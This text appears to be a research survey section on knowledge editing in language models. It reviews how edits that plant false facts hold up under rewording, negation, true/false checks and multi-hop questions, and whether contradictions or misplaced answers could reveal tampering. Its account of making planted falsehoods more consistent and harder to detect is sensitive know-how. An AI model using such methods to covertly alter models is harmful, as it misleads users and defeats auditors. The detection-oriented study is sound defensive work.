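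Most edits survive most rewordings. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) report in *Everything is Editable* that ROME's accuracy on one benchmark was 77.9 per cent on the original questions and 68.4 per cent on paraphrases, while MEMIT's fell from 74.8 to 64.3 per cent. ROME's accuracy fell much more, from 44.1 to 23.6 per cent, when they made the edit at the last token of the question instead of the last token of the subject. Rewording a question usually leaves its subject unchanged, which probably explains much of the difference.

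Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, found a similar drop with newer editors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested AlphaEdit and two meta-learning editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit. They also compared ways of scoring, including teacher forcing, which many editing papers use. Teacher forcing gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer while testing each next one. In free generation, the model continues from its own words, as it does for a real user. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on zsRE questions, with the inserted answers taken from the dataset.

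| Editor | Teacher forcing, edited question | Free generation, edited question | Free generation, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 18.1 | 16.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 67.8 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 64.8 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 49.2 |

The scoring method affects the score more than rewording does. AlphaEdit's score fell by 18 points when the model generated its answers freely, and by another 10 when the questions were also reworded. Those scores used exact matching, which rejects a correct answer if it is worded slightly differently. When a stronger language model judged the answers instead, AlphaEdit scored 84.4 per cent on the edited questions and 77.8 per cent on the reworded ones.

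Gu, Huang and colleagues also measured how much more probable each edit made the new answer than the model's original answer, using the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. With AlphaEdit, this averaged 14.4 on the edited question and 10.9 on rewordings, so the new answer was typically over a million times more probable than the old one on the edited question and over 50,000 times more probable on rewordings. With UltraEdit, the average fell from 2.95 to 0.99, or from about 19 times more probable to less than 3 times. Rewording is therefore much more likely to bring back the old answer after a weak edit than after a strong one.

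Published paraphrase scores are averages over many prompts, so they don't show whether trying five rewordings would expose most edits or only the same minority each time. Unedited models also change their answers when the wording changes, so a single inconsistent answer is poor evidence of an edit.

### Adding "not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, changed the meaning of the prompt instead of just rewording it. In one example, they edited the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. A model that had learned this as a fact should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but should not give that answer when the prompt ends in "is not". They also reversed the edit, inserting "is not English" and then asking what her mother language is.

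They tested nine editors, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit and EMMET, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each dataset they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and counted how often the output exactly matched the new object. The ranges below are percentages and cover all nine editors in Llama. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model judged whether the inserted statement was true or false. MQuAKE is a benchmark built for questions that combine several facts, and Wiki-Counterfact contains false statements, such as the claim that Carl Sagan worked for the BBC.

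| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96–98 | 67–77 | 76–86 | 46–77 |
| zsRE | 94–96 | 83–89 | 82–92 | 60–71 |
| MQuAKE | 78–97 | 52–65 | 67–82 | 16–34 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78 | 4–8 | 34–56 | 46–66 |

On the first three datasets, the edited model gave the new object after "is not" in more than half of cases. Qwen did so in 52 to 75 per cent of CounterFact cases. Liu and colleagues' results on Wiki-Counterfact don't support their conclusion that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. Llama gave the new object after "is not" in at most 8 per cent of cases there. It still ranked the new object above the old one in 76 to 81 per cent of cases, so it must mostly have given some third continuation.

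The way these edits work makes the failure likely. A language model processes text from left to right, so the key vector at "Darrieux" cannot depend on whether "not" follows, and the edit changes the layer's output there identically for both prompts. The model can take the "not" into account only when it processes later tokens, and the search for the value vector never tests a negated prompt. Liu and colleagues compare the result to adversarial examples, in which a little meaningless noise makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. They think the edit finds a shortcut from the subject to the target word without changing the model's knowledge about the subject.

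The second column is weaker evidence for that view than it looks, because "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" is true and an unedited model might well complete the sentence that way. Liu and colleagues give no scores for unedited models, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from editing. The third column is stronger evidence. There, the edit inserted the true statement that her mother language is not English, and the model then usually answered "English" when asked what her mother language was.

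The negation test has another problem as a way to find edits. A model that completes both "is" and "is not" with the same word has contradicted itself, but it may do the same with unedited facts. Without a comparison between edited and unedited facts, the test can only show that a known edit is shallow.

### Asking whether it is true

The true-or-false test produced more contradictions in Qwen than in Llama. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Qwen gave the new object for 93.4 per cent of the facts but labelled only 37.3 per cent of the inserted statements true. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0 and 31.2 per cent. A user who asked Qwen whether its false answer was true would therefore often be told that it was false. Llama labelled 76.5 per cent of AlphaEdit's false statements on CounterFact true, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the edit only makes the model associate two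 words.

These percentages aren't detection rates. Liu and colleagues left out the statements that a model called true both before and after the edit, and those it called neither true nor false before the edit. They also didn't measure how often an unedited model rejects its own correct answers, which would determine the number of false alarms. The models had received 2,000 edits, so a model with one planted fact may behave differently.

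Offering both the old and new answers can have a similar effect. Gu, Huang and colleagues gave their edited models both answers as options, sometimes with "uncertain" as a third. The models chose the new answer much less often than their scores on open questions would suggest, and some went back to the old one. Reddy and Kuo found the same weakness in multiple-choice tests. A user who doesn't know the old answer would have to guess it to try this.

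### Extra context and longer answers

Text placed before the question can also undo an edit. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that carefully designed prompts make edited models return to their original answers. Gu, Huang and colleagues gave edited models passages that supported the old answer, the new one or a third, or were unrelated to the question. A passage supporting a third answer easily overrode the edit. Such an override is weak evidence of tampering, because unedited models also tend to follow text in the prompt. A return to the old answer after a prompt that never mentions it would be stronger evidence.

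Long answers give the model more chances to contradict the edit. Gu, Zhang and colleagues had people rate answers to 20 edited questions on a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 meant essentially correct. After ROME edits, the average rating fell from 3.05 to 2.40, although 91.6 per cent of the edits counted as successful. They point out that the usual score is based only on the first token, so an edit can count as successful even if the answer begins with the new object and immediately goes wrong.

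In *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), people compared whole passages from a ROME-edited model with passages from the unedited model and from human writers. The ROME passages kept to the edited fact and the topic nearly as well as the human ones, but readers rated them below the unedited model's on almost everything else, and they contained fewer statements that the reference facts supported. The edited model therefore kept to the false fact fairly well over a whole passage, and the damage was mostly to the surrounding text. That damage would make a reader doubt the passage without showing which statement was planted.

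Farquhar and colleagues' method for long texts could help narrow this down. It splits a passage into separate claims, has a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers to those questions. Unlike basic semantic entropy, it varies the wording as well as the random seed. They tested it on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, an unedited model. On an edited model, it would still fail to flag any falsehood that the model repeats under every question, which, judging by the paraphrase scores, is most of the inserted falsehoods.

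## Do the consequences of the falsehood follow?

The consequences usually don't follow. A model edited with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit can give the false answer nearly every time someone asks about the edited fact, and still fail most questions whose answers depend on that fact. The falsehood does carry over to other names for the subject, and to some questions that use the edited fact as their first step. Newer editing methods designed to make the consequences follow do considerably better.

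In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these consequences ripple effects and define them as the triples that a model would have to add, change or delete to match a world in which the edited fact was true. Some edits have far more ripple effects than others. Moving Rome from Italy to France would also change the country of the Colosseum and of everything else in the city, whereas giving the musician Prince another sibling would affect only a few facts about his family.

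### One changed citizenship

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses an edit that makes the American baseball player Eddie Mathews a citizen of the United Kingdom. If that were true, some answers would have to change, some would have to stay the same, and others might or might not change.

| Question | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|
| What is the capital of the country he was a citizen of? | Changes from Washington to London |
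| What is that country's currency? | Changes from the dollar to the pound |
| Was he a citizen of the same country as Charles Darwin? | Changes from no to yes |
| Which sport did he play? | Stays the same |
| What is the capital of the United States? | Stays the same |
| Which country did he live in? | Open |
| Did he hold a second citizenship? | Open |

The answers that change combine the edited fact with one the model already has, such as London being the capital of the United Kingdom. Researchers call each fact in such a chain a hop, so the first question in the table is a two-hop question. Yao and colleagues asked edited models this question. The model edited with MEMIT answered Moscow and the one edited with AlphaEdit answered Birmingham, both of which are wrong whether or not the edited fact is taken as true.

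Questions that the false fact leaves open make poor tests because no answer to them is wrong, but they are easy to mistake for questions about its consequences. For example, Cohen and colleagues list the language spoken in Rome among the facts that would change if the city were in France, although a city can change country and keep its language.

### Six kinds of consequence

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as subject-relation-object triples. Its three subsets add up to 4,000 edits, although the paper's abstract gives 5,000. Half of the edits insert facts that were new to Wikidata in the months after July 2022, which older models could not have learned. The other half insert false facts. They made these by taking 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects and replacing each object with one from another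 triple with the same relation, so that a country's capital, for example, becomes some other city.

To generate the questions, they listed by hand which relations depend on which. For example, a change of mother affects a person's siblings, aunts and uncles. They wrote a logical rule for each dependent relation and applied the rules to Wikidata, which gave about 19 to 27 questions per edit. The questions fall under six criteria, which the table illustrates with an edit that adds Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of Prince.

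| Criterion | Example question | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince becomes an answer |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession becomes an answer |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe becomes an answer, since Prince founded the label |
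| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe becomes an answer |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | None, it is still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | None |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions that the model could handle before the edit. A low score therefore can't be due to a failed edit or to gaps in what the model knew beforehand. They tested ROME on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and MEND on GPT-2 XL. Averaged over the six criteria, accuracy ranged from 38 to 66 per cent. ROME did better in larger models. The next table shows accuracy for GPT-2 XL on four of the criteria, averaged over the three subsets.

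| Editor | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

The scores for relation specificity are about as bad as those for the other criteria, although this criterion only requires the model to keep its answers unchanged. The model had answered these questions correctly before the edit, so the edit made it lose most of its correct answers about the subject's other properties. ROME's high specificity score on CounterFact doesn't reflect this damage because that benchmark tests specificity on different subjects. The key vector barely depends on the relation, so a question about Prince's mother retrieves the altered value just as a question about his siblings does.

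Popular subjects are harder to edit consistently. ROME's score for logical generalisation in GPT-J was 53.8 per cent on the random facts but 5.5 per cent on the popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because popular subjects have more related facts. If so, a falsehood about a famous person or place would leave more contradictions than one about an obscure village.

Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures from each of three ROME-edited models and found that the models repeated their old answers in only 20 to 27 per cent of them. In the rest, the models declined to answer, with phrases such as "a mystery", or gave a wrong object or unrelated text.

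Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. On the random facts, LLaMA averaged 82.5 per cent this way and 48.7 per cent with ROME. GPT-3, which they could test only with the prompt, averaged between 77.7 and 90.3 per cent on the three subsets. It was weak on logical generalisation, with about a third correct on two of the subsets, partly because it often declined to answer. The models could still work out many of the consequences when the fact was in the prompt, so ROME's lower scores must come largely from the way it stores the fact.

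### Chains of two to four facts

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) focused on longer chains in *MQUAKE*, in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. One question is where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Andrew Stanton created the film and worked for Pixar, so the answer is Emeryville. Two edits then make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. Watt worked for that university, so the correct answer becomes Beijing.

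Zhong and colleagues kept a chain only if GPT-J could recall every original fact in it, after seeing eight example questions, and every unedited fact in the altered chain. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a model passed if it answered any of them correctly. The full set contains 9,218 chains with false edits, and the experiments used 3,000 of them. The table gives percentages. In the last column, the prompt encouraged the model to write out its reasoning step by step (chain-of-thought prompting).

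| Model and editor | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Chain question, direct | Chain question, steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| Vicuna 7B, unedited | – | 62.4 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Vicuna 7B, ROME | 99.7 | 92.1 | 6.9 | 12.1 |

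After editing with MEMIT, GPT-J recalled 96.2 per cent of the edited facts but answered only 7.0 per cent of the questions that depended on them. The fair baseline is its score before editing, which was 40.5 per cent. Even an unedited model that knows every fact in a chain fails to connect them more than half the time, so a failure to draw the consequences of a fact doesn't prove that someone edited it.

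The failure also occurs when the inserted facts are true. Zhong and colleagues built a second set of facts from real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as Rishi Sunak replacing Boris Johnson as British prime minister. MEMIT successfully inserted all of them, yet GPT-J's accuracy on the chain questions fell from 34.3 to 0.3 per cent.

One proposed remedy, MeLLo, leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores the edits in a separate memory. The model splits a question into simpler ones, answers each, and checks each answer against the most similar fact in the memory. With MeLLo, GPT-J answered 38.9 per cent of questions correctly when the memory held the edits for one question, but only 14.2 per cent when it held the edits for all 3,000 questions.

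### Newer models and harder questions

GPT-J dates from 2021, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. Yao and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the separate steps of each chain, whether edited or not, and to the whole question. IFMET and CaKE are editors designed for chains, and CaKE was developed by Yao and colleagues.

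| Editor | Llama 3, single steps | Llama 3, whole chain | Qwen2.5, single steps | Qwen2.5, whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 27.0 | 73.4 | 40.7 |
| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 | 75.4 | 10.7 |
| MEMIT | 76.3 | 11.5 | 82.6 | 11.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1 | 10.1 | 73.8 | 12.6 |
| IFMET | 81.9 | 23.2 | 83.7 | 25.7 |
| CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 | 90.6 | 61.4 |

The three standard locate-and-edit methods did little better than in 2023. AlphaEdit protects unrelated facts, but this does not help a model use the new fact.

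Chains of single answers are also an easy case. Many relations have several objects, and many questions require comparing two lists. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,924 questions of this kind. In one, the model must name the places where both *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were filmed. The locations listed for *Pacific Heights* are San Francisco and Los Angeles, and *Christine* originally has only Los Angeles, so the answer is Los Angeles. An edit adds San Francisco and New York to the list for *Christine*, which changes the answer to San Francisco and Los Angeles. The model has to add the new locations to the list, keep the old one, and leave New York out of the answer because only *Christine* has it.

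Cheng and colleagues tested four editing methods on five models and found that most did only moderately well. MeLLo's accuracy was 39.47 per cent with GPT-4o-mini but 3.83 per cent with the small Qwen2.5-3B, which shows how much this type of method relies on the model's ability to follow instructions. Methods that change the weights tended to do better in the smaller models, while methods with an external memory tended to do better in the larger ones.

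### Why the edit misses the question

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the main cause with an edit that changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers Hartford when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers Madrid when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso held citizenship.

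The second question doesn't contain the word "Spain". How strongly a ROME edit acts depends on α, the match between the current key and the edited one. At the edited layer, the model is still processing "Picasso", so the key belongs to Picasso and α is close to zero. The model identifies the country and looks up its capital in later layers, which the edit didn't change and which still hold the old answer.

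Zhang and colleagues tested this account on unedited GPT-J using the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. At the end of the two-hop prompt, the signal for the unnamed subject (Spain, in the example) peaked at layers 15 to 17 and the signal for the final answer at layers 21 to 24. MEMIT writes to layers 3 to 8 of this model. Suppressing the unnamed subject at layers 17 to 19 made the final answer less probable, while suppressing an unrelated word had no significant effect.

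If this explanation is right, an edit should work better when its subject appears in the question. When the question is "Who is the mayor of the capital of Spain?", the model processes "Spain" at once, so an edit to Spain's capital takes effect before the model uses the capital's name to find the mayor. Zhang and colleagues edited GPT-J with PMET, which also changes early layers. Accuracy was 64.3 per cent when the edited fact came first in the chain and 2.9 per cent when it came second. Before editing, the figures were 50.6 and 41.7 per cent.

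The contrast was smaller on their wider test, which includes longer chains and several edits at once. The PMET-edited model answered 12.1 per cent of the questions correctly when the edits came early in the chain and 6.5 per cent when they came late. With late edits, it still gave the old answer to 41.9 per cent of the questions, down only slightly from 44.3 per cent before editing.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested the explanation by applying ROME to GPT-J at different layers and asking two-hop questions. These are the percentages the edited model answered correctly.

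| Layers edited | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 |

Editing a deeper layer lowers two-hop accuracy when the edited fact comes first and raises it when the edited fact comes second, as the explanation predicts. The second column understates the benefit of depth, because deep edits are also less robust to rewording. When He and colleagues rephrased the direct question about these facts, the model gave the new object in 79.7 per cent of cases with an edit at layer 5, but in only 28.1 per cent at layer 20. As a share of those rates, two-hop accuracy rises from about 5 per cent at layer 5 to 36 per cent at layer 20. The keys probably explain much of the lost robustness. The average similarity between a subject's keys in the original and reworded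 prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

Evidence from WISE, an editor that adds new weights near the end of the network, also supports this. Yao and colleagues found that WISE did worse when the edited fact came first in the chain, whereas ROME did worse when it came second. The model may already have used the old version of the first fact before it reaches WISE's layers.

Missed keys can't explain every failure. Even in the best case, ROME at layer 5 correctly answered only 28.3 per cent of He and colleagues' two-hop questions. Sometimes the edited model gives the new object instead of the answer to the next step, a form of editing overfit. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) describes one such model, which answered "China" to follow-up questions that it had answered correctly before the edit.

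Not all models resolve the facts in a chain in order. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) found a separate cluster of active feed-forward networks at layers 17 to 22 of GPT-2 Large during two-hop questions, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) links failures in unedited models to weak recall of the later facts in the early layers, before those facts should appear under the simple account. Yao and colleagues could already detect the unnamed middle entity around layer 6 of Llama 3, on average, at the end of the phrase describing it. An edit in an early layer could in principle act on the entity there, but only if the entity's key at that point resembled the one that the editor computed from its name. The low scores suggest that it often doesn't.

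### Edits work in one direction

The same dependence on the subject's key makes edits one-directional, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge for ROME. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should name the tower when asked for Rome's most famous iron landmark. That question contains "Rome" but not "Eiffel Tower", so the edited key doesn't appear and the model answers as it did before the edit. Changing this answer would require a second edit with Rome as its subject.

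Thibodeau (2022), cited by He and colleagues, found that ROME edits often fail in the reverse direction. Some of the logical generalisation questions in RippleEdits test for this, since the sibling relation is symmetric. *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts, calls logical generalisation the most challenging kind of ripple effect.

### What carries over, and what better editors achieve

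Edits carry over most clearly to other names for the subject. Accuracy on subject aliases was at least 86.8 per cent in every combination Cohen and colleagues tested. The model presumably turns "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" into similar keys before they reach the edited layer. Thibodeau was more pessimistic about synonyms, but RippleEdits only counts aliases the model already understood.

Models also follow the consequences of an edit more often when they write out their reasoning, which fits the explanation above. Once the model has written that Picasso was a citizen of Spain, "Spain" is part of the text and passes through the edited layers. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, this raised ROME's accuracy in GPT-J from 7.4 to 19.9 per cent, and MEND's on the real-world changes from 16.0 to 38.2. The gains would probably be larger if a missing key were the only problem. However, these models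 were imitating a few worked examples, while many current models reason at length before they answer. Yao and colleagues left such models to future work, so scores for direct answers may exaggerate how often a current system would miss the consequences of an edit.

Three newer methods narrow the gap by storing the fact in more of the network. Zhang and colleagues' IFMET makes an ordinary edit in the early layers, then edits deeper layers using two-hop prompts such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". When the edited fact came late in the chain of reasoning, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 6.5 per cent with PMET to 33.4 per cent with IFMET, and the share of questions on which it gave the old answer fell from 41.9 to 24.3 per cent. The improvement depended on editing the deeper layers. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy was 28.4 per cent with those layers included,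 but 15.1 per cent when two-hop prompts were used to edit only the early layers, no better than PMET's 15.9.

He and colleagues copied the edit into six layers, which raised accuracy for edits in second place to 39.8 per cent. But specificity on CounterFact fell from 76.3 to 17.0 per cent, and the score for fluent, unrepetitive text more than halved. These figures contradict their conclusion that the method maintains language quality. Nearly all users would notice that something was wrong with such a model.

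CaKE comes closest to making a model behave as if the false fact were true. For each edit, a language model writes training tasks that can't be solved without the new fact. If the edit makes someone a citizen of Japan, one task states that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and asks which page mentions the person's country. Yao and colleagues then train the edited model on these tasks with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a small addition to each weight matrix it adapts. Accuracy on whole chains reached 57.3 per cent in Llama 3, about twice the unedited model's score, and 61.4 per cent in Qwen2.5, about one and a half times the unedited model's score. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, accuracy was 65.4 per cent, compared with 53.2 per cent after LoRA training on the plain facts alone.

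These figures come from the developers of CaKE, who reimplemented IFMET because its code was not available. They checked for side effects with general tests of knowledge and reasoning, on which Llama 3 lost about one point or less, but not with questions about neighbouring facts. CaKE needs a set of generated tasks for every edit and changes all the layers of the model, whereas ROME changes one matrix. Someone planting a falsehood can therefore make it more consistent, but only by changing much more of the network.

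## Can answers to related questions give an edit away?

Answers to related questions can probably give away some edits, but contradictions between them are poor evidence, because unedited models contradict themselves too. A better clue is the false answer turning up where it makes no sense, such as a person's name in reply to a question about a college. No published study seems to have tested how well either clue detects edits in a mixture of edited and unedited facts.

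### Counting contradictions

Suppose a tester who sees only a model's answers asks it about a fact, such as Eddie Mathews's citizenship. She then asks about things that depend on it, such as his country's capital and currency, each in a new conversation so that the model can't copy its earlier answers. She also asks about the other facts involved, here the capital and currency of the United Kingdom. Finally, she counts the contradictions, which are sets of answers that can't all be true. The model contradicts itself once if it says that Mathews was British and that London is the British capital, but names Washington as the capital of his country.

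The test is attractive because she doesn't need to know whether Mathews really was British. But a contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. If the answers about the capital and the currency both fit the United States, the citizenship answer looks wrong. That inference assumes the model gives its old answers to the related questions, and in most of the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined, it didn't.

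An edited model can contradict itself over a longer conversation. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, GPT-4 played a user who chatted with Llama-2-7B-chat about topics close to an edited fact, without revealing the new object. Each of the 50 dialogues concerned a false fact that MEMIT had successfully inserted. In 38 per cent of them, the model first gave the new object, then denied it and returned to the old one. In another 22 per cent, it retracted the new object without settling on either. One edit had made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, and the model gave confused answers when the conversation turned to his work as a biologist. Obvious inventions appeared in 78 per cent of the dialogues, including a claim that the United Kingdom borders China across the Pacific. Treating these percentages as evidence of editing would require comparing them with results from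 dialogues about unedited facts.

People read those transcripts. A tester who wants to use a language model instead has to choose it carefully. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models 380 sets of contradictory statements about the locations of fictional places. GPT-4o detected the contradiction in 15 per cent of cases and Llama-3-8B in 9 per cent, whereas the reasoning model o4-mini detected it in 99 per cent.

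### Contradictions in unedited models

The tester needs to know how often an unedited model contradicts itself about true facts. The available measurements only approximate this. Before any edit, GPT-J failed most of Zhong and colleagues' chain questions, and ROME edits made failure only about 1.6 times as likely. The tester would therefore need many questions per fact to tell an edited fact from an unedited one.

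Larger models also answer related questions inconsistently. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) analysed about 100 million statements that earlier researchers had collected from GPT-4.1 by asking it about one subject after another. They took 100 statements that named someone's spouse but had no matching reverse statement in the collection, and asked the model who that spouse was married to. It was right 9 per cent of the time. This overstates the usual rate of inconsistency, because they chose cases where the reverse was already missing. Some of the original statements may also have been false, since only about 75 per cent of the collection was accurate.

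The best comparison of one model before and after editing comes from Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. They trained a small model (83 million parameters) on simple sentences about a partly invented world. Some sentences contained "and", "or" or "not", and others stated that a claim was true or false. After editing the model with a form of LoRA fine-tuning, they measured how far its probabilities broke the rules of logic, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one.

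| Type of sentence | Average error before editing | Average error after editing |
|---|---|---|
| With "not" | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| With "and" | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| With "or" | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Calling a claim true or false | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The first three errors would barely help a tester judge whether someone had edited the model. The last one rose, which fits the finding that edited models often reject their own false answers when asked whether those answers are true. But Hase and colleagues acknowledge that this model had memorised its sentences without learning what the logical words mean. A larger model might be more coherent before editing, so an edit might stand out more.

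### Which answers should have changed?

To count contradictions, the tester must also know what follows from a fact, and often nobody does. Suppose an edit states that the Eiffel Tower is near Tokyo. This could mean that the tower is now in Japan or that Tokyo is now in France, depending on which location is held fixed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, call the facts held fixed the deduction anchor. The editing boundary is everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together.

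They argue that benchmarks usually choose the anchor badly. If it is empty, hardly anything follows except rewordings of the edit. If it includes every fact that doesn't directly contradict the edit, it can imply that the tower is in both Japan and France, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Language models don't reason by classical logic, so the proof doesn't predict what an edited model will output, but it shows that a bare triple can leave the right answers to related questions undecided.

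An experiment with unedited models supports this. Liu, Yu and colleagues gave models a sentence that falsely placed a city near one in another country, then asked which country the first city was in. The models became less certain of their answers, and the drop seemed larger in models that reason better. An uncertain answer to a related question may therefore be reasonable. Llama 2 became more certain when given a description of an event that could have made the new fact true, but a tester who sees only answers has no such description.

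Hase and colleagues also point out that if Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. Other consequences are only probable. In their invented world, one edit changed the university that Grace Stone Coates attended. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model didn't make that change. Across all cases where an edit should have changed a second answer like this, the model's agreement with an ideal reasoner fell from 97 to 1 per cent. A tester couldn't count these failures as contradictions, because a graduate of any university can become a producer.

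Even a real contradiction can have several causes. Hase and colleagues list the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, and the possibility that it imitates different authors in different contexts. GPT-4.1, an unedited model, did badly even on consequences that leave no doubt, such as the fact that marriage works in both directions. A tester who used only such consequences could therefore still mistake an unedited model for an edited one.

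### The false answer in the wrong place

Some wrong answers point more directly to an edit. After an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, a model may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, call this editing overfit. Their benchmark, EVOKE, has 1,489 edits and questions to which the answer inserted by the edit is never correct. One edit changes the musician Spike Hughes's city of origin from London to Philadelphia. The questions for it include which food is associated with the city he comes from (cheesesteaks), what his profession is, and where Max Mosley comes from.

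For each question, they measured the probabilities of the new object, the correct answer and the answer from before the edit. Their editing overfit score is the share of questions for which the correct answer is more probable than the new object, so a high score means little overfitting, despite the name. The answer modify score is the share for which the correct answer is more probable than the old answer. The table gives the results, in per cent, for multi-hop questions in GPT-J. LTI is the remedy that Zhang, Ye and colleagues propose.

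| Editor | New object | Correct answer | Old answer | Editing overfit score | Answer modify score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 5.20 | 12.61 | 94.16 | 30.66 |
| ROME | 41.03 | 17.96 | 3.65 | 34.91 | 80.92 |
| ROME with LTI | 11.12 | 17.17 | 6.43 | 69.83 | 77.43 |
| MEMIT | 25.80 | 18.49 | 5.82 | 50.49 | 75.67 |
| MEMIT with LTI | 16.35 | 17.01 | 7.17 | 61.44 | 70.31 |

ROME raised the average probability of the new object from 0.27 to 41.03 per cent, more than twice that of the correct answer. The edit's consequences still partly carried over, since the correct answer became more than three times as probable as before and was more probable than the old answer on 81 per cent of the questions.

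The overfitting depends on the subject, as expected from edits that act through the subject's key vector. The next table shows the new object's average probability, in per cent, for other questions about the edited subject and for the same question about another subject.

| Model | Question | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Same subject | 0.50 | 35.39 | 22.68 |
| GPT-2 XL | Other subject | 0.33 | 1.01 | 0.85 |
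| GPT-J | Same subject | 0.63 | 54.15 | 33.45 |
| GPT-J | Other subject | 0.31 | 2.51 | 0.95 |
| Llama 2 7B | Same subject | 0.74 | 21.82 | 39.09 |
| Llama 2 7B | Other subject | 1.18 | 2.09 | 3.87 |

Zhang, Ye and colleagues suggest that MEMIT overfits less than ROME because it spreads each edit over several layers, but MEMIT overfitted more in Llama 2. Other editors differ. MEND raised the new object's probability in GPT-J to about 12 or 13 per cent on both kinds of question, and ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 56 per cent on questions about other subjects. A model edited by fine-tuning might therefore name Steve Jobs as the founder of Amazon too.

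A repeated answer is a more specific trace than a contradiction. The tester only has to notice that "Philadelphia" can't be anyone's profession, without working out what should follow from the fact. The repetition also shows which answer is suspicious and which subject it belongs to, whereas a contradiction leaves open which of several facts is wrong. In GPT-J, ROME made the new object 86 times as probable on other questions about the subject, compared with the factor of 1.6 for failed chain questions.

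The factor of 86 makes the test look better than it is, however, because an unedited GPT-J would be expected to score low on a link between Spike Hughes and Philadelphia. A tester who doesn't know the new object would take the model's direct answer and look for it in the model's answers to other questions. The right comparison is therefore how often an unedited model repeats its own direct answer, such as "London", when asked other questions about Hughes, which the EVOKE scores don't measure.

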